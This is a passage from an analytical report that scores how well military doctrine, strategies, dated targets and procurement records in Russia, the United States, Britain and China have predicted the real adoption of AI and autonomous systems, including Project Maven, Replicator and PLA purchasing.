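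Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russian security, coined the term "Gerasimov doctrine" on his blog. Riddle's *Russia's Armed Forces Under Gerasimov, the Man Without a Doctrine* describes it as a clever name that Galeotti never meant literally. He retracted it in 2018 in the *Foreign Policy* article "I'm Sorry for Creating the 'Gerasimov Doctrine'", as Romeo Squared (2018) reported. In a journal article the same year, quoted in Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018), Galeotti wrote that the phrase suggested a concrete plan and a disciplined state able to carry it out, when Russia was closer to an improvising mess of feuding interests.

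Gerasimov's article mostly described what he thought the West had done, for instance in the Arab Spring, so Ruzic (2026), in *The wargaming signalling paradox*, calls it descriptive rather than prescriptive. Readers also interpreted it as a plan for Crimea after Russia had seized it. Anyone who used the supposed doctrine to forecast the following decade would have expected Russia to rely mainly on subversion and disinformation, but in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

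An officer's account of a foreign army can reveal something about the officer's own army. Soviet journals presented the reconnaissance-strike complex as an American idea, and the Soviet military dictionary called it a foreign term, while Soviet troops were training with complexes of their own. Outsiders could check the writings against Soviet exercises, whereas the commentators of 2014 relied heavily on one article.

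### Submarines and merchant ships

The American rule on submarine warfare was clear, binding and public, but it did not predict how the United States used its submarines. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States agreed that submarines must follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the ship's passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. A 1936 protocol, which Germany also accepted, repeated the rule. Americans had strong reason to take it seriously, since German attacks on merchant ships had helped bring the United States into the First World War. The US Navy's 1941 instructions still contained the rule.

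On 7 December 1941, within about five hours of the first bombs on Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines went on to sink more than 1,000 merchant ships, accounting for over half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

Anyone checking each year whether the United States obeyed the rule would have recorded eleven years of perfect compliance. That record was nearly worthless for predicting wartime behavior, because the United States fought no naval war in those years and gave up nothing by obeying. It would have been more useful to ask how the rule would hinder submarines in a war. A submarine is fragile on the surface and has no room for a merchant ship's crew, and a ship with a radio can call for help. Japan also depended on imports by sea, so obeying the rule would have made it harder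 to cut off its supplies. In 1941, senior American officers secretly discussed dropping the rule.

The Navy also had the means to break the rule as soon as someone allowed it. It had designed its long-range submarines mainly to scout for the fleet and attack warships, but they could attack cargo ships too. The campaign took longer to succeed because faulty torpedoes hampered it until late 1943.

Some limits hold in wartime. The main armies in Europe had stocks of poison gas during the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably did more to prevent their use than any text.

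### How far the cases apply to software

Software can reach the battlefield much faster than ships or missiles. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) writes that early laser-guided bombs spent years in trials and minor roles, partly because the services argued and doctrine adapted slowly. But the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used algorithms to find objects in drone video, went from training to live operations in under a year, and Ukrainian developers update their Delta battlefield system within days. Kreps's examples all reached users, so they show how fast adoption can be rather than how fast it usually is.

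Because working software can enter service so quickly, Kott and Perconti's test of whether a technology exists should come closer to showing whether it is used than it did for tanks. The 87% accuracy they found for information technologies is therefore a more relevant starting point for data-sorting AI than the overall 76%, although it is still an upper limit. AI inside a weapon also depends on factories to build the weapon, so forecasts about it should be less accurate. The long horizon of the forecasts is less reassuring, because a writer in the 1990s could be five years out about a gun and still be roughly right, but the same error about software could span several generations of it.

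Adamsky's sequences may also matter less for AI. Copying software costs little, so a shortage of factories would not hold back AI software as it held back Soviet precision weapons, although computing hardware remains expensive. Soldiers can also adopt commercial tools without permission, as some did with GPS receivers in the 1990s. Kreps calls this "shadow" adoption. India deployed an AI air-defence network called Akashteer in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it. Armed forces in any country, whatever its culture, could therefore use AI before they write doctrine for it, and predictions based on official texts would then miss more deployments.

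Misreadings like the one of Gerasimov's article could be harder to correct when they concern AI, because foreign observers can watch an armoured division on exercise but can't easily see which program its headquarters is running.

The submarine case applies most directly, because a weapon that attacks with a person's approval may need only a changed setting to attack without it. Like the torpedoes, the software might then perform badly for some time. But a forecaster who reads a rule on human control should ask whether the force could break it immediately with its existing equipment, and how much of a disadvantage obeying it would be in a war.

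## The United States and Britain: dated plans and what was fielded

A plan with a number and a deadline is easy to check against the outcome. The United States has set several such targets for unmanned and autonomous systems since 2000 and, on a strict reading, has missed every one that has come due. Project Maven, by contrast, began in 2017 with a short memo and no numerical target, and every American combatant command now uses the software that grew out of it.

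### A third of the force by 2015

Section 220 of the U.S. Congress's *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* set two goals for the armed forces. A third of their deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind the front, were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Remotely controlled machines counted, so the forces could have met both goals without any AI. A congressional committee added $246.3 million to speed up the technology.

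A law has more authority than most texts, and Congress also pays for the equipment. But Congress had set a goal rather than a requirement, and the services would have to give up crewed aircraft and vehicles to meet it.

In 2010 the aircraft that would have attacked distant, well-defended targets still had pilots. On a generous reading, the armed Predator and Reaper drones then flying over Afghanistan count, but they were slow and depended on weak enemy air defences. Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006 to 2011, recalled struggling to persuade Air Force leaders that even such drones were an integral part of the service's future.

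The Navy came closest to the kind of aircraft Congress had in mind, with a carrier-launched drone for surveillance and strike. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Kathleen Hicks and Aaron Sherman, reports that the Navy first lowered its requirements and the Pentagon later turned the project into the MQ-25 Stingray, a tanker that refuels other aircraft. Hicks was deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025 and Sherman was the deputy secretary's speechwriter, and both watched the change from inside the Pentagon. They report a general view that the drone met cultural resistance in the Navy, but allow that the decision may have been right for that programme.

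The Army had planned an autonomous navigation system for its Future Combat System, a family of crewed and robotic ground vehicles. After it began cancelling those vehicles in 2009, it moved the navigation system to a new robot for dealing with roadside bombs, among other jobs. In 2011 it cancelled both, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, conceded before the deadline that the Army would fall well short of the target. In Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*, she called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult.

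Not everyone agreed that technology was the obstacle. In July 2015 the head of Kairos Autonomi, a robotics company, insisted in a press release that the technology for unmanned ground vehicles already existed (RoboticsTomorrow, *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD*, 2015). The company had a commercial interest in that claim, but it and Shyu could both have been right, since a vehicle that can drive itself on a test range may still be too costly or unreliable to replace a tank. Kott and Perconti considered only whether a technology existed, so by their standard the goal might have counted as at least half true.

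The 2001 goal was a reasonable forecast of the Army's direction but badly wrong about timing and scale. Years later, a chief of staff told senators that the Army was "aggressively pursuing" unmanned vehicles linked to crewed ones, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Replicator

Hicks announced the next big target on 28 August 2023. Under an initiative called Replicator, the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in multiple domains such as air and sea. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Officials drew on Ukraine's use of large numbers of cheap drones and wanted to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops.

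Hicks and Sherman write that, before the announcement, a small team checked whether the services already had enough suitable systems in their budgets and whether the Pentagon could find about $500 million a year. The team judged the goal ambitious but realistic. Hicks then announced it before anyone had chosen the systems, partly so that opponents inside the department could not weaken it.

The announcement was therefore a plan, a way to commit the bureaucracy to that plan, and a signal to China. Hicks's team publicised the goal and the timetable to deter China but kept most details secret. Chinese state television responded with a programme that showed a hologram of Hicks, and other Chinese commentary dismissed the plan as a fantasy.

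Some Americans also doubted the timetable. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a congressional hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could move that fast only in very limited circumstances, outside its normal rules. Officials still expected to succeed. In December 2024 Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which was coordinating the work, expected to reach the goal by July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, Hicks also said the program was on track.

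The deadline was August 2025. At a Brookings (2025) event that month, T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase until early that summer, said the team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that the Pentagon would not give a number. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), citing one former defence official, also puts the total at only hundreds by the deadline.

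Yet *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that the former chief declared success. The two verdicts are consistent if the goal was to buy thousands of drones, as Maher's article describes it. But Hicks had promised to field them, and by that standard Replicator probably fell far short. Delivery also doesn't show that forces deployed the drones. MeriTalk quotes an official saying that they were "not just for exercises", but the Pentagon has released little about how forces have used them.

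The score could be too low, because the exact number is classified (Washington Times, 2025). In June 2026, Hicks and Sherman could not say whether industry had delivered enough by the deadline, but they thought the Pentagon might have reached the goal since. Fye and colleagues allowed technology forecasts a margin of 30% of the forecast period. For a two-year plan that is about seven months, so several thousand deliveries by March 2026 would have counted as success.

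The delay had at least two likely causes, budget problems and faults in the systems themselves. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and passed no regular defence budget for 2025. Responsible Statecraft summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting that some systems were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make, and that some "existed only as a concept" when officials selected them. This is hard to reconcile with the team's earlier judgment that the technology was ready. The Pentagon also struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack, so the part of the plan that depended most on AI was among the parts that lagged.

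Hicks and Sherman mention another programme that offers a rough base rate. The Pentagon field-tested 23 experimental projects that it thought could help the services fight together, and nine (39%) were mature enough to pass to the services for further development and production. Those nine still had to be produced and reach units in quantity. Replicator needed many systems to succeed at once, so a forecaster who knew only this figure should have put its chance of arriving in full and on time well below 39%.

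The Pentagon has since set a much larger target of acquiring more than 200,000 small drones by 2027 through its Drone Dominance Program, which focuses on cheap one-way attack drones. Military operators fly competing models in trials called Gauntlets, and the best performers get orders. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first trial and plans to buy about 60,000 more after the second. Together, these make up about 45% of the target.

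Two more main rounds should follow at intervals of about six months, with the last in the autumn of 2027. The Pentagon could therefore order the full number in time and still receive many of the drones after the year ends. The trials show quick progress. Only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet flew 10 kilometres, while all 11 models in the long-distance part of the second flew 15. But the target is a number of drones, with or without AI, so the Pentagon could meet it even if pilots steered every one by radio.

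### The strategies without numbers

The Pentagon's general AI strategies of 2018 and 2023 are harder to score because their public texts didn't specify how many units would have AI tools by a given year. The 2018 strategy, summarized publicly in February 2019, listed broad uses such as helping commanders understand a situation, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, and simplifying office work. The 2023 strategy on data, analytics and AI added goals such as faster and more precise "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

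Both predicted the uses of AI reasonably well. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that AI was predicting when Air Force planes needed maintenance, piloting small surveillance drones on special operations missions, and helping Ukraine. But the listed uses were so broad that some system would probably fit each one. Part of the 2018 text also described work already under way.

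The 2018 strategy was a mostly accurate guide to what the Pentagon would use AI for, but AI had not spread across the whole force within five years. In November 2023 the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, many of them still in testing. Gregory Allen, a former senior Pentagon AI official, told Bajak that the department was struggling to adopt even the previous generation of machine learning. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's current technology chief, has made a similar complaint. Michael has an obvious interest in criticising earlier administrations, but Allen's remark supports his complaint.

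### Project Maven

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Maven's founding memo in April 2017. A small team's first, narrow task was to use computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to help analysts get through drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. American drones were filming more than people could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives an example in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

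The memo predicted that task well, since the algorithms reached live operations in under a year, but it gave little idea of what came next. Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on the project, reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led it, and his backers had intended from the start to use AI to target people and objects.

Cukor wanted one digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and strike. Google was supposed to build it, but some of its employees protested in 2018 against working on "the business of war", and the company did not renew its contract. Cukor then took the idea to Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System.

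Its first big operational test came in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. American staff in Europe set up a targeting cell, but the algorithms did not work on snow or tanks. The Americans had technology companies retrain them overnight, partly on images of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv. They then passed locations to the Ukrainians, sometimes within seconds, and called them "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target.

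Since then the platform has spread to every branch of the American military. It draws on more than 150 data feeds and the work of more than fifty companies. NATO began using a version in 2025, and by that October ten of its members were seeking to use it for their own forces. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has a large role in Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding language models had raised it to 5,000. These are estimates of capacity from an agency with a stake in the program, and they don't show how many of the targets were the right ones. US forces used the system in the 2026 war with Iran.

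On a strict reading, the memo predicted the video analysis but not the targeting role. Work had also given the team a wider objective, which was to turn the Pentagon's mass of data into useful intelligence quickly. A loose reading of that objective could include a targeting platform, but it would also include almost any intelligence software.

The Google employees who protested had anticipated that role better than a literal reader of the memo would have, by asking what a military would eventually want from software that finds people and vehicles in drone footage. Cukor's intentions were an even better guide, but outsiders couldn't know them in 2017. Manson first met Cukor in mid-2024, when the system was already a success, so hindsight may have shaped Cukor's account of what he had always planned.

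Cukor also forecast that remaking the US military around AI would take twenty years. Putting AI into the routine work of every major command took about nine, but if he meant changing how the whole force is organised and equipped, the forecast can't be judged until 2037. Either way, he was more cautious than the officials who set two-year deadlines.

Maven has done much less well inside weapons. The Pentagon tried to adapt its algorithms for drones and trained them on images of Chinese warships. They sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but according to Manson the effort partly "fell flat" because the software was hard to fit to many kinds of drone, the algorithms arrived late, and companies preferred to use their own. This matches the gap that Kott and Perconti found between forecasts about information and forecasts about physical things.

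The Air Force did not publish Doctrine Note 25-1, on AI, until April 2025, eight years after Work's memo and three years after the targeting cell for Ukraine. JBSA News' *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions two "real-world examples" from the note. One is software that predicts maintenance, which Bajak had found in use in 2023, and the other is Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside piloted fighters, whose prototypes first flew only later in 2025. So the note recorded one existing use and presented a planned one as if it also existed, a fault Mattis warned of in Chinese military writing.

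### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, set out its newest plan in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants an "AI-first" force, a familiar aim, as Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) points out. More useful for scoring predictions are the plan's seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader and an aggressive timetable. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, lists them as Agent Network, Ender's Foundry, Enterprise Agents, GenAI.mil, Open Arsenal, Project Grant and Swarm Forge. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), written for defence contractors, also describes aggressive orders to share data.

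Hegseth promised that the Pentagon's AI office would define measures of deployment speed for all seven projects within 30 days and then report at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Under the strategy's "model parity" rule, the newest commercial models should also be available to the department's users within 30 days of their public release. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney, a serving naval officer, counts this rule among the strategy's main requirements.

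Outsiders can check little of this, because the reports go to officials. The Pentagon's split from Anthropic, a leading developer, will also make it hard to follow the parity rule, which calls for offering the latest models within a month.

The projects have moved forward, but the public evidence is mostly of launches and trials. GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial language models, opened in December 2025, so its inclusion in the January strategy was not a forecast. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). The same month it chose 25 companies for Crucible 2, an event in the Swarm Forge project (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge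 Initiative*). Neither the launch nor the selection is a deployment under the definitions used here.

The department uses the Maven Smart System daily, so the critics who have called its strategy "AI peacocking", or display, go too far. But the label fits some of the new material. Relaunching an existing service as a pace-setting project does not add to what the force can do, nor does unveiling a project in June that Hegseth had already named in January.

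Staffing is another sign of where the effort is going. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI, and by February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Responsibility for drones has also moved. Replicator went to a new group under Special Operations Command in 2025, and in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for all unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Reorganisation may speed things up, but a forecaster should allow for some delay while people adjust.

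### Britain

British plans contain fewer numbers, and most of their target dates have not yet arrived. In the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, the Ministry of Defence aimed to become "AI ready" and to be the world's most effective defence organisation for its size in the use of AI. The second goal cannot be scored, because nobody has defined how good a country of Britain's size should be at using AI.

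In January 2025, two and a half years into the strategy, the Commons Defence Committee found that the ministry's practice lagged behind its rhetoric and that the ministry still tended to treat AI as a novelty instead of a core part of its equipment. This is the committee's judgment and not a count of systems, but it suggests a low score on scale. If strategy papers with no target date get a five-year horizon, the final assessment is due in June 2027.

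The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 was much more specific. In it, the government promised to invest more than £1 billion and deliver a "digital targeting web" in 2027. The web would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, so that one service's drone or satellite could find a target for another service. This is a good forecast to score because it names a use and a year. The scorer still has to decide what counts as delivery, since ministers could declare the web delivered after linking a few units.

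Maven is a useful comparison because it is also largely software for finding and passing on targets. It took five years from Work's memo to the cell that supported Ukraine, and longer to reach every American command. The British have allowed about two and a half years for something similar, but they are starting later and can buy technology that already works. They will therefore probably have a limited version in 2027, but probably not a web that all three services use routinely by then.

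The newest British commitments mostly concern money, data and partners. The government's Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems up to 2030 (Cole and Wilkinson, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, 2026). In August the prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that makes Britain the first foreign partner allowed to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. In September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, and on 2 December the government named the first two winners of a scheme that backs British AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

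None of these means that a unit has a system, but some are weaker evidence than others. A budget line makes it more likely that the forces will buy something. Ukrainian data could matter as much, judging by the American algorithms that failed in 2022 until engineers retrained them on local images. Cole and Wilkinson also describe worries in Westminster that reliance on American technology gives Washington a "kill switch". If that risk is real, the timing of British plans depends partly on American decisions, which no British text can predict.

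### The scores

Three American numerical targets have come due, for aircraft, ground vehicles and Replicator drones. On the strict reading, all three were missed. A forecaster who gave each target a 70% chance would have a Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. A 20% forecast would score 0.04. If Replicator counts as a success because the drones were on contract, the scores become 0.36 and 0.24, so the 20% forecast still does better.

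Three cases are far too few to give a failure rate, and they are famous partly because they disappointed. Urgent programmes can work. Gates rushed tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and GAO judged in 2009 that the programme had succeeded because it used proven technology and kept its requirements minimal. It also had an almost unlimited wartime budget. Replicator had neither advantage in full, and the British targeting web will at best have proven technology and minimal requirements, but not the budget.

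The table gives each claim a verdict on use, timing and scale. Where a text had no date, the horizon is five years.

| Claim | Due | Outcome so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | Deep-strike aircraft still had pilots | False alarm |
| US: a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Army fell well short | False alarm |
| Maven memo: AI to sort drone video | 2022 (assumed) | In operations in under a year | Hit |
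| Maven as a targeting platform, not in the memo on a strict reading | None | In use from 2022, now in every combatant command | Miss |
| Cukor: twenty years to remake the US military around AI | 2037 | Widespread use after about nine years | Open |
| US 2018 strategy: maintenance, awareness, office work | 2023 (assumed) | Some systems in use, many projects still in testing | Hit on use; no figure for scale |
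| US 2023 strategy: faster targeting | 2028 (assumed) | Maven Smart System in wide use | Early hit on use; no figure for scale |
| Replicator: thousands of autonomous systems | August 2025 | Hundreds delivered, thousands on contract; exact number secret | False alarm; hit only if contracts count |
| US: more than 200,000 small drones | 2027 | About 30,000 ordered, about 60,000 more planned | Open |
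| US 2026 strategy: speed measures for seven projects | February 2026 | No public confirmation | Unresolved |
| US 2026 strategy: seven projects | 2031 (assumed) | One already running, others at launch or trial stage | Open |
| UK 2022 strategy: an "AI ready" ministry | 2027 (assumed) | Committee found practice behind rhetoric in 2025 | Open, doing poorly on scale |
| UK targeting web | 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
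| UK: over $6.6 billion for autonomous systems | 2030 | Money allocated | Open |

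## China: writings on intelligentized warfare and what the army tries to buy

China's main official idea about military AI is intelligentized warfare, or war shaped by AI, and it has no deadline. It belongs to the last of the three overlapping stages into which the PLA divides its modernization. Mechanization gives units modern vehicles and weapons. Informatization connects them through data networks, for faster command and more precise strikes. Intelligentization adds AI to analyse the data, advise commanders and control unmanned weapons. Units can be at different stages at the same time. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) quotes an analyst who found some PLA units using networked sensors and drones while others were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns.

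### What the leadership has endorsed

Intelligentization first appeared in the Chinese government's 2015 defence white paper. In 2017 the national AI plan called for AI to support command, war simulations and weapons. That October, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. The 2019 white paper and the 2021 five-year plan repeated the aim.

These texts have the highest authority in China, but they are poor forecasts because they name broad uses and give no dates, scale or rules on human control. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that definitions of the term were deliberately vague.

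The goals with near dates concern the stages before intelligentization. In 2017 Xi set a goal of basic mechanization by 2020, and in 2020 the PLA announced that it had "basically achieved" it. That counts as a successful prediction, but the PLA was judging its own progress, and "basically" allows for a lot of unmechanized equipment, such as towed guns. The PLA then set 2027, its centenary, as the date for becoming fully mechanized and informatized. It will probably announce success then too, but that will be little evidence of how it uses AI.

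Xi returned to the subject at a meeting of the party's top leaders on 30 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xinhua's Chinese version places these tasks in the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Under the five-year horizon used here for undated texts, the 2017 call should have been met by 2022. Four years later, the leadership still described the system as something to build, so the 2017 call predicted the direction correctly but the scale too early.

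### What officers and theorists expected

Officers, engineers and academics have published thousands of commentaries and articles on intelligentized warfare, most of which express personal opinions. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI and future war. The writers generally expected AI to link weapons and soldiers, find targets faster, improve commanders' decisions and gradually remove people from the battlefield. Some also expected coordinated drone swarms and advances in psychological warfare.

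Some of the writers whom Fedasiuk and colleagues quote made more specific predictions. Two PLA analysts predicted that armies would measure combat time in seconds. Two logistics officers thought that large stockpiles would become unnecessary because software would get supplies to the right place at the right time. A professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expected machines to collect and analyse information about propaganda audiences. The boldest prediction was that machines would fight other machines.

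Theorists disagreed about how much to leave to the machines. Liu Peng, a professor at a PLA university, wrote in 2020 that most decision systems kept humans in the loop, and wanted to bring machine learning further into combat decisions. Wang Ronghui, a scholar with past ties to a PLA academy, accepts that people and machines fight more efficiently together but argues that winning takes human initiative and creativity, according to the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*

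A few articles fall between opinion and policy. In September 2025 the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, printed an article by Chai Shan that called the future form of air warfare "inevitably intelligentized". Its publication there suggests that the argument fits the official line. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a US Air Force research institute saw in the article "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

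### Three sets of purchasing records

Purchasing records are a useful check on these writings, because a unit that asks for bids has started to commit money. A request for proposals shows what a unit wants, and an award notice shows that it has chosen a supplier. CSET has analysed three large sets of these records.

Fedasiuk and colleagues started from 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts. A search for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm" found 523 contracts. The team removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as those that mentioned "learning" but concerned military education. That left 343, or 1.9% of the public contracts.

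| Use | Contracts, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Unmanned and autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft | 121 |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 |
| Simulation and training | 22 |
| Command and control | 15 |
| Target recognition | 14 |
| Other | 41 |

These counts are rough. Contract notices rarely explain what "intelligent" means, so some of the vehicles counted may be flown by a person using remote control. One state-owned space company and its subsidiaries awarded 82 of the contracts, so not all the buyers were military. The average contract with a listed price was worth only $240,000, and about a quarter of the 66,207 records were confidential or secret, so the largest AI programmes are probably missing.

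The team also estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is roughly 1.9% of its equipment budget, so the team seems to have assumed that AI's share of the budget equals its share of the public contracts, which makes the figure a rough guess at best.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million and averaged about $256,000, so the typical public contract was still small. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% increase, but their counts imply 20%.

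The later study found 1,039 notices, about three times the 343 contracts from a similar period of 2020, but an unknown part of that increase comes from differences in counting. The later study used a language model to help identify the notices, and its definition of AI included data collection and labelling.

The third set is the most informative about what the PLA wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. They translated the documents with a language model and then read a large subset themselves. Most requests had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many prototypes and doesn't expect all of them to succeed.

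They did not count requests by use, because many were vague or covered several uses. They also left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports. The documents are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check which ones they chose to describe.

For its report *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), Datenna, a company that sells access to procurement data, searched more than 850,000 military procurement records since 2020. It flagged 1,617 tenders, about 0.2% of the records, that used Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence". That is a tenth of CSET's share for 2020, partly because Datenna searched for fewer words and compared the result with all records instead of equipment contracts alone. Neither percentage is very informative about how important AI is to the PLA, though a change over time within one dataset might be.

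### Which ideas turn up in the purchases

Official texts and PLA requests clearly match on decision support. The 2017 plan called for AI to support command, and in 2023 and 2024 PLA units requested software to predict political events from news and social media, help commanders plan, and control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think one reason the PLA wants such systems is that it doubts its officers' judgment. In 2020, by contrast, only 15 of the 343 contracts concerned command and control. Demand may have grown since then, or more of it may have become public.

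The PLA also wants AI to find ships and submarines. Units asked for software to recognise submarines in sonar data, combine readings from several kinds of sensor, and improve torpedo homing. In 2021 Fedasiuk and colleagues forecast that for another five to ten years the PLA would probably keep investing in AI to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare, and so far they have been right.

Cognitive operations, which aim to change what opponents believe and decide, are also prominent. One unit asked for a deepfake system that could swap faces in video and draw on material in at least ten languages. Another wanted a language model to gather information online about the targets of influence operations. The professor who expected machines to study propaganda audiences described this kind of tool quite well.

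War between machines is harder to find in the procurement records. Most requests for targeting software covered finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few covered assessing damage afterwards. However, procurement documents summarised by The Decoder include drone swarms that identify and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves, as well as robot dogs and humanoid robots. China says it wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. The records show that the PLA is exploring components of a war between machines, mostly as prototypes.

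Many requests were for security at military bases, including one for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Others were for tools to search phones for signs of gambling or forbidden internet use, and the people under surveillance may be the PLA's own personnel. The theorists discussed above predicted none of these uses, perhaps because they are dull to write about. They are also easier than using AI in combat, so they may well become routine sooner.

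All these matches deserve some scepticism because the PLA asked for AI on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. A list of uses copied from an American journal would probably have matched its requests about as well. The Chinese texts add the most where they explain why the PLA emphasises something, such as submarines or officers' judgment.

### Whether admissions of weakness predict better

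Of the 130 articles that Bresnick read, 59 discussed obstacles to military AI. Their authors worried about seven things in particular:

- **Data.** Some military data exists only on paper, and services struggle to share the rest. Because China has not fought a war for over four decades, it also lacks combat data for training weapons.
- **Sensors.** Chinese sensors are worse than the best foreign ones, especially under water.
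- **Communications.** Jamming can cut the links to drones, and large swarms need much more capacity.
- **Network security.** An enemy could break into systems or corrupt their training data.
- **Trust.** Commanders may not believe recommendations that nobody can explain.
- **Standards.** Developers build equipment that doesn't work together.
- **Testing.** No test can cover every situation in a war.

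Most of these authors thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy" compared with other powers. Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement.

Such complaints are worth taking seriously because the articles address other Chinese specialists, which makes them less likely to be propaganda for foreigners, and because criticising the PLA in public can damage a career. Given that risk, Bresnick also counted polite recommendations as admissions of a problem. But engineers who want funding benefit from describing gaps, and many of the problems affect every army. Authors outside the PLA wrote most of the 59 articles and may not have known about secret work. The search terms combined AI with words such as "weapon" and "deterrence", so articles about command software or logistics may be under-represented.

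In 2023 and 2024 the PLA requested tools to combine and store data, detect submarines, connect swarms and defend networks, which address four of the seven weaknesses. By this rough test, the weaknesses predicted the requests well, but no better than the ambitions did, partly because the two overlap. For example, if one officer writes that AI will find submarines and another complains that the PLA can't find them, both statements would predict the same request.

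Admissions of weakness seem to predict timing better. A reader who believed the complaints of 2020 would have expected slow progress, and Takshashila still saw a gap between demonstrated abilities and inflated expectations in January 2026. But military technology usually progresses slowly, as the American targets showed, so predicting slow progress takes little insight. Complaints about software can also become outdated quickly. Almost all the articles Bresnick reviewed predate the spread of powerful language models, and PLA units have since asked for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

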